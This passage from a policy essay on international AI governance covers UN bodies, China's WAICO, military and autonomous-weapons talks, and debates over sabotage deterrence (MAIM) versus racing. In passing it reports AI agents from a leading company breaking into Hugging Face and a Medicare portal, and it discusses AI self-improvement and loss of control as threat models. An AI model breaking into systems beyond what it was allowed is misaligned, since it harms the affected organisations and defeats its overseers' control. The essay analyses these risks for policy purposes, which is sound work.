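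That consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the experts, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

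The UN's AI panel works much faster than its climate panel, the IPCC, but has weaker procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, explains that the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries. The AI panel reports every year without their approval. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide it, but richer countries refused, and the resolution that created the panel did not specify how to set its working rules. The panel is also not fully independent of companies, since four of its 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

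The experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report's central warning was that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI’s capabilities". The co-chairs chose not to recommend any policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. One co-chair, Bengio, also leads the International AI Safety Report. The two reports agree on many of the main risks, but because he leads both, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

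### What the Geneva meeting decided

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Any UN member could take part, and 163 of the 193 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

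The meeting made no binding decisions. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, as NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports. They saw governments and other participants converging on four points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a lot for development if countries build their own capacity as well as gaining access to the technology.
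- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would publicly object to any of the four points. According to a UN transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked at the opening for more than they contain, including common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them.

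One reason is that participants wanted different things. People and organisations sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That order is reasonable for a government without data centres or trained regulators, because it can't check a frontier model until it has people who know how.

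The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The General Assembly has not authorised a third session. If the second produces another summary that everyone can accept, it will be hard to tell whether governments are slowly building agreement or avoiding the difficult subjects.

Support for the panel and the Dialogue also depends on who proposes it. In November 2026 Russia, joined by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, proposed a resolution backing both. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted for it, 72news (2026) reported. European governments had voted for the panel's members nine months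 earlier. They may have disliked Russia's sponsorship, or the passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI, which CNews (2026) says drew particular resistance. The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December.

In September the United States and China had also taken opposite positions in the Security Council. According to CNews, the American representative rejected global management of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China gives up little by taking this position as long as the United States blocks any agreement that would put it into practice.

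### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has also set up a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. WAICO is meant to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and make sure AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no duty to test models, report accidents or limit anything.

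The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). They also include ten African countries, among them Ethiopia, and 12 Asian countries, among them Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The United States and its Western allies did not join. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought the organisation was mostly for show and said few African countries had joined, although they make up about a third of the 29 founders.

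So far, China's own promises are more concrete than the organisation's. The day after the signing, Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Shared equally among 134 developing countries, the training places come to between seven and eight per country each year. That many places could make a difference to a small ministry but not to a country's workforce. The free release of Chinese models may matter more, but developers can download them whether or not their country belongs to WAICO.

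The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. It is only a limited rival to WAICO, because it deals with supply chains and its declaration is not binding. After the US government's June order cut off Anthropic's foreign users, many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to Brookings.

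### Military AI without the two leading militaries

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and that November it published a revised version. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Countries that endorse it promise to check that their military AI complies with the laws of war, test it, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version left that out, so the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima a year later went further on this point than the declaration.

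The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for responsible AI in the military domain. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither power was among them. The text listed 20 voluntary principles, including human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and careful testing.

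The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back against adversaries. The comparison is only partly right, because a state that signed could have ignored the principles without penalty, so signing would have given an adversary very little advantage. The refusals are therefore a bad sign for stricter rules, though both governments might accept between themselves terms they won't sign alongside many other states.

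At the UN, large majorities favour limits on military AI. In December 2024, the General Assembly affirmed by 159 votes to 2 that international law applies to military AI. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Assembly resolutions are not binding, and most of the countries that vote for them are not building the most advanced weapons.

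### Autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without needing human approval for the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A new protocol could bind the states that accept it, but all members must first agree to adopt it.

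Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible text but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. China has supported a ban in earlier talks, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody could stop after launch and that meet several other conditions, and few armies would want such weapons.

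Russian objections to procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). After negotiating until past four in the morning on 21 November, the 128 members gave the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. This is some progress, because the experts now have to write an agreement rather than discuss what one might contain. But Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the members could still be arguing in 2028 about whether the agreement should be binding.

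The conference ended two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent says the two presidents agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions, yet in the same week American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on weapons that attack without human approval. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can follow a principle without wanting a treaty about it. But the diplomats' opposition suggests that whatever the presidents said had not changed the American negotiating position.

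InfoCom (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention. Governments used such a process for landmines, and more than 160 countries have joined the resulting 1997 treaty, though the United States, Russia and China have not. The treaty helped make mines less acceptable, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left it because they feared a Russian attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure to leave if they had an armed neighbour that had not joined.

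### One agency or many bodies?

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A single agency could set one threshold for dangerous models, send inspectors who answer to all its members and receive every accident report. Governments would also find it harder to reject a rule in one forum and claim to follow a weaker one in another.

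An AI agency could also copy the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty by offering computing power and training to countries that accept safety checks. The offer would suit the governments that put capacity-building first in Geneva. It would do less to persuade the United States and China, which already have the technology and most need checking.

An international agency with inspectors would also take time to set up. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it did not open until 1957. A government that voted against a panel with no powers is unlikely to admit an agency's inspectors soon.

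In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment predicted that AI would be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions rather than a single one. Its paper identifies four jobs for international bodies: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting collective security. Separate bodies can work on all four at once, choose members to suit each task and start without waiting for a treaty. But they can also easily duplicate simple work and neglect difficult work. Two groups of experts, led by the same scientist, now assess AI risks for governments, and several bodies offer training to poorer countries, but no international body has the authority to investigate an AI accident or inspect a frontier laboratory.

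Even those who favor having many separate bodies want something to connect them. At the Brookings meeting, one speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a single framework agreement with annexes that governments would negotiate. It would cover a common approach to evaluating frontier models, fairer access, and compatible rules across borders. Governments could start with the parts they already agree on. The risk is that they would complete the annex on training courses but never the one on frontier models.

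For now, having many separate bodies is the only realistic choice, because the United States will not accept a strong central one. But the present bodies are not good enough. The most valuable addition would be a small body that investigates serious AI accidents and publishes technical findings, as air-crash investigators do. It would need the cooperation of a few companies and governments rather than all 193 UN member states.

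### Will the clubs harden into blocs?

Participants in the Brookings meeting worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. Countries can still join both groups. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica. Brazil belongs to WAICO, attended the 2026 G7 summit as a guest and helped lead the push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Companies in several countries use both American and Chinese models.

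This overlap causes no problems while neither club requires much of its members. It would become difficult if Washington sold its best chips only to countries that stayed out of Chinese bodies, or if WAICO adopted tests that American models would fail for political reasons. Before then, the clubs could cooperate in modest ways. For example, Kazakhstan could ask both to recognise the same format for accident reports, which would not require Washington or Beijing to join the other's organisation.

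### Should two states set the terms?

Many governments object to letting the two leading powers set the rules. At the UN in February 2026, the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, called for frameworks that guarantee them a fair part in shaping AI governance. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the Geneva meeting that AI was "too consequential to be shaped by a few".

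An agreement between Washington and Beijing could conflict with other countries' interests. For instance, if the two agreed to stop publishing the weights of powerful models, that might reduce the risk of misuse everywhere, but it would also deprive other countries of models they can run and adapt themselves. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Geneva meeting that poorer countries lack the capacity to test and audit AI, and that open models let them build tools for local needs, Xinhua reported. His point is fair, even though China gains influence when others depend on its open models.

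The opposing argument is that agreement among all countries could take too long. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). If the two governments that host most of the largest AI machines had to wait for everyone else, they might never limit anything. A limit on those machines would make other countries safer even if they had no say in it.

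It makes sense for the United States and China to act first on the most dangerous models and for others to join later, as happened with the 1963 test ban, which began with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. But warnings about accidents should go to other countries from the start, because the victim may be in one of them. Even if the incident channel had existed in June 2026 and OpenAI had reported its agent's break-in at once, the two texts published in September would not have required anyone to tell Australia. Washington and Beijing could fix this by promising to pass each warning to every country affected, without giving up control of anything else.

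## Would deterrence or a decisive lead be safer than cooperation?

The United States and China could also try to stay safe without an agreement, which matters because they have signed so few. Each could threaten to wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, or the United States could try to stay far enough ahead to have time to be careful. But both plans depend on the rival reacting as the plans' supporters expect, and that may be no more certain than the rival keeping an agreement.

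### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the case for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might invent weapons that disarm everyone else, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure its rivals. If the state lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger. They would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

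They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival might escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting its training runs, then openly attacking it through computer networks and, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Governments would explain these steps to each other in advance, so that a small attack would be understood as a warning and not the start of a war. The plan also includes controlling the spread of advanced chips and making sure the United States doesn't fall behind.

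In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics by arguing that MAIM would not introduce sabotage into a peaceful world, because spies already watch rival laboratories and military hackers already prepare attacks on them. Their best argument is that if a race to superintelligence would provoke attacks anyway, it is better to agree on warnings and limits first. But this assumes that governments will soon see a rival's AI as a threat to their survival. In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that neither government seems to think this way yet. If he is right, publicly threatening sabotage could make governments more afraid of each other's AI, when the threats are meant to manage that fear.

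### Can a rival see the danger in time?

Deterrence by sabotage needs good intelligence, as an arms control agreement does. Large data centres are easy to find, but the dangerous step may be a new training method, which photographs would not reveal. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that sudden advances could surprise a rival. False alarms are an equally serious problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that a rival has started a bid for dominance, and that its opponent's spies raise the alarm in 80% of the years when it has and 10% of the years when it hasn't. An alarm would then be right only 47% of the time, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be attacking an ordinary project more often than not.

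Hendrycks and Khoja rightly answer that poor intelligence is a danger in any race. But a government can't undo the mistaken bombing of a data centre, while an inspector who misreads the evidence can ask for another visit.

Both sides also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that this stage might last only days or weeks, which would be too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

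A vague red line works better when crossing it is a single, visible act, such as blacking out a power grid. AI research, however, may become autonomous gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of this change may already be visible, because AI coding agents do a crucial part of AI engineering. Each month's increase in autonomy would be too small to justify an attack, so a rival might never find the right time to launch one.

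### Can the damage be limited?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt because security at most laboratories is lax, large data centres are hard to put underground and few companies supply the best chips. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) point out that few have done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between skilled opponents. If AI also helps laboratories defend their networks, missiles may be the attacker's only remaining option.

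Past attacks on nuclear programmes have delayed them, but have sometimes led the target to try harder. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put far more people and money into its secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China and the United States can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran could not do. A closer precedent is from 1963 and 1964, when the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites. It decided against an attack, China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the two countries learned to deter each other.

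The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to stop a determined government. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. By the threshold used earlier for inspections, G/(G + L), sabotage must work at least 91% of the time to deter a state if dominance (G) is worth ten times the extra loss from sabotage (L), and every time if sabotage adds no loss.

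*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of disaster might not restrain a state from racing. In its nuclear comparison, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V. If it fails, the attacker loses D to retaliation. The attacker also loses I by striking, whatever the outcome. Attacking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With π at 0.5 and I at 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 when D is 100, and more than 1,002 when D is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make a strike less attractive. In the model's AI race, D does not affect the decision, because waiting does not reduce the chance that someone else causes the disaster. That conclusion depends on the rival racing whatever the first state does.

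Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat of sabotage may not stop a rival. They argue that it would still help, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose a less dangerous way to develop its AI. Sabotage might therefore delay a project even if it fails as a deterrent.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the public did not learn for five days whose agents were responsible. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory while both governments were threatening sabotage, Beijing could easily have taken the accident for a deliberate first attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Anonymity helps the attacker, but it also makes innocent explanations harder to believe, so an incident channel would be more necessary under MAIM than without it.

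### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing, and prepare their societies to recover from AI-related harm. Deterrence would then rest on the ability to strike back after an attack, as it did in the Cold War, rather than on constant readiness to attack first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems and infrastructure more resilient instead of joining an all-out race.

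Better-protected hospitals and power grids would be useful whoever is right about superintelligence. But Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, and under MAIM, heavy protection against sabotage could be a sign of a bid for dominance. Building a data centre inside a mountain might reassure Americans but convince China that the United States was preparing such a bid. Dispersal would also make chips harder for inspectors to count.

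### The case for staying ahead

A country that is far ahead can stop to test an AI system without losing first place, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The leader can also write the standards that others later adopt, and a democratic government may be less likely to use AI for conquest or repression. Supporters of a decisive lead see a close race as the most dangerous outcome, since neither side can pause without risking its position.

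American officials tend to emphasise winning more than the caution that winning might allow. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win, and Trump has posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how early worries about misuse of AI in general narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. US policy then combined support for American developers with efforts to slow Chinese ones.

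Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connects the lead more directly to safety. He told ChinaTalk that powerful AI would be like adding a country of 10 million people who are all brilliant in every field. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that chip controls could keep such power with the United States and its allies, at least for a while. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

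His essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combines chip controls with a call to slow down. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In July, employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to pace development. They were asking for less than a halt, because governments could develop ways to slow down together before deciding whether to use them.

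Amodei's position is consistent if the controls give American companies time and they use it to work on safety. Anthropic also profits when Chinese competitors have fewer chips, which is a reason to ask for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Beijing rejects both containment and a slowdown. It calls the chip rules economic coercion, and its national plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. From China's position, a slowdown with the chip controls still in force would preserve the American lead and require China to stop trying to close it. A Chinese official could sincerely worry about losing control of AI and still refuse those terms.

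### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. A gap remained in September, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index of tests and Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a leading downloadable Chinese model. The roughly 12-point difference cannot be converted into months, and these figures exclude unreleased models.

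The seven-month American lead is longer than any of the training pauses that American companies announced in the summer of 2026, so the United States could have more such pauses without losing first place to China. But Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the top of the same index in early September, so if either paused alone, it would fall behind the other long before it fell behind a Chinese company. The national lead therefore leaves time for caution only if the companies slow down together, and Trump has resisted rules that would require them to.

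A seven-month lead may also be too short to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that complete dominance may require being many steps ahead rather than one. Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly argue against MAIM that a country only months behind may have little to fear from its rival's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI that improves itself could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage.

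The leading country could also lose its lead if a rival stole its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third level on a five-level security scale, which is too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. RAND finds that even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could also let a country that loses the initial race pull ahead later.

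A lead does not prevent accidents either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from a leading company in the leading country.

### What CoCom achieved

The West tried to keep a technological lead throughout the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods to withhold from communist countries, and each enforced the lists through its own laws.

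The Soviet Union remained well behind in computers and chips. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's machines, which gave it access to existing software but left its engineers following designs that were already several years old. The Soviet lag is some evidence that denial works. However, Soviet factories also had little competition and poor supplies, so the Soviet Union would probably have lagged even without CoCom. We can't separate the two causes because we have no Cold War with open trade for comparison.

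Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg helped a Leningrad shipyard obtain banned machines for cutting submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before it. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls had also cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985.

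Controlling chips today is easier in some ways than controlling technology was during the Cold War, because a few companies in friendly countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But China is harder to restrict than the Soviet Union was, because it has a much stronger civilian industry and trades with almost every country.

Critics say that controls also push China to build its own chips. Beijing already wanted to do so and set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies, which could previously buy from Nvidia, a reason to buy from Huawei and help improve its chips. The controls probably slow China for now and make it more self-reliant later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money,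 which suggests that the controls do slow China.

If so, the American lead in computing power is temporary. Washington could use it to improve safety or offer part of it in exchange for limits, but it would be risky to assume that the lead will last until technical alignment is solved.

### When would racing make sense?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether a country gains by racing even if it cares only about itself. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. The argument for racing, as they reconstruct it, rests on four assumptions:

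- AGI is possible soon.
- Whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else.
- National security depends on who that is.
- Another country is racing or probably will.

They begin with a prisoner's dilemma that represents this view, then change its payoffs. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because haste makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers further. With these payoffs, restraint is best if the other side also holds back, but racing is still better if it doesn't.

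They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. Still, the numbers show which change most affects the choice to hold back. The first three rows below use their payoffs, and the last two vary them. The final column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Required chance that the rival holds back |
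|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is high enough |
| After the first two changes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| After all three changes | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |
| Rival dominance is far worse | 5 | 3 | 1 | −10 | Above 85% |
| A mutual race is worse than rival dominance | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Any chance is enough |

For the third row, if the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p exceeds 1/3.

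In these tables, the danger of a race is therefore not enough to make restraint the better choice. That happens only after the last change, which assumes that cooperation is possible and brings large benefits. Someone who doubts that the two countries can verify an agreement could reasonably leave the value of mutual restraint at 3 and still choose to race. The result also reverses if racing alone is worth more than 5. A government terrified of living under its rival's control needs to be much more confident that the rival will hold back, as in the fourth row.

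If a mutual race would probably end in extinction, the fifth row applies, and holding back is better even if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their tables. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about three estimates: how bad a race would be, how bad losing it would be, and whether one side's restraint affects the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that restraint does affect the other side, because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They cite research from 2025 that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in October 2026, but two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so they don't confirm it independently.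 If China has a secret project, outsiders are unlikely to have evidence of it.

### Can the three approaches work together?

The Cold War combined all three approaches. When Nixon signed missile agreements with the Soviet Union in May 1972, each country could destroy the other, and CoCom, the Western export-control group, was still restricting Soviet access to computers. Those restrictions did not prevent arms control, partly because the Soviet Union had enough missiles to feel secure without Western chips. China cannot separate export controls from arms control as easily, because it needs chips to catch up in AI.

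Deterrence can support an agreement by adding a penalty for breaking it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept inspections only if they fear what a rival may do without them, and they hope threats of sabotage will lead to verified limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence could give states more time to cooperate, though they are unsure whether it is worth the risk of war.

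The threat of sabotage makes inspection harder to agree on, because a list of data centres for inspectors is also a list of targets. India and Pakistan faced a similar problem with their nuclear facilities. They signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite serious fighting. The United States and China could likewise promise not to attack declared AI sites while keeping the threat of sabotage for undeclared ones, which would give each country a reason to declare its sites honestly.

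A decisive lead is hard to combine with deterrence, because the closer one side gets to dominance, the more reason the other has to attack. The leader also has less reason to accept limits. A modest lead is easier to combine with an agreement, especially if the leader is willing to trade some of it away. For example, Washington could license the sale of a limited number of chips to Chinese companies that report where the chips are and allow checks. China would get computing power it can't yet make for itself, and the United States would learn where the chips went. If either side broke the terms, the other could end the deal at the next shipment.
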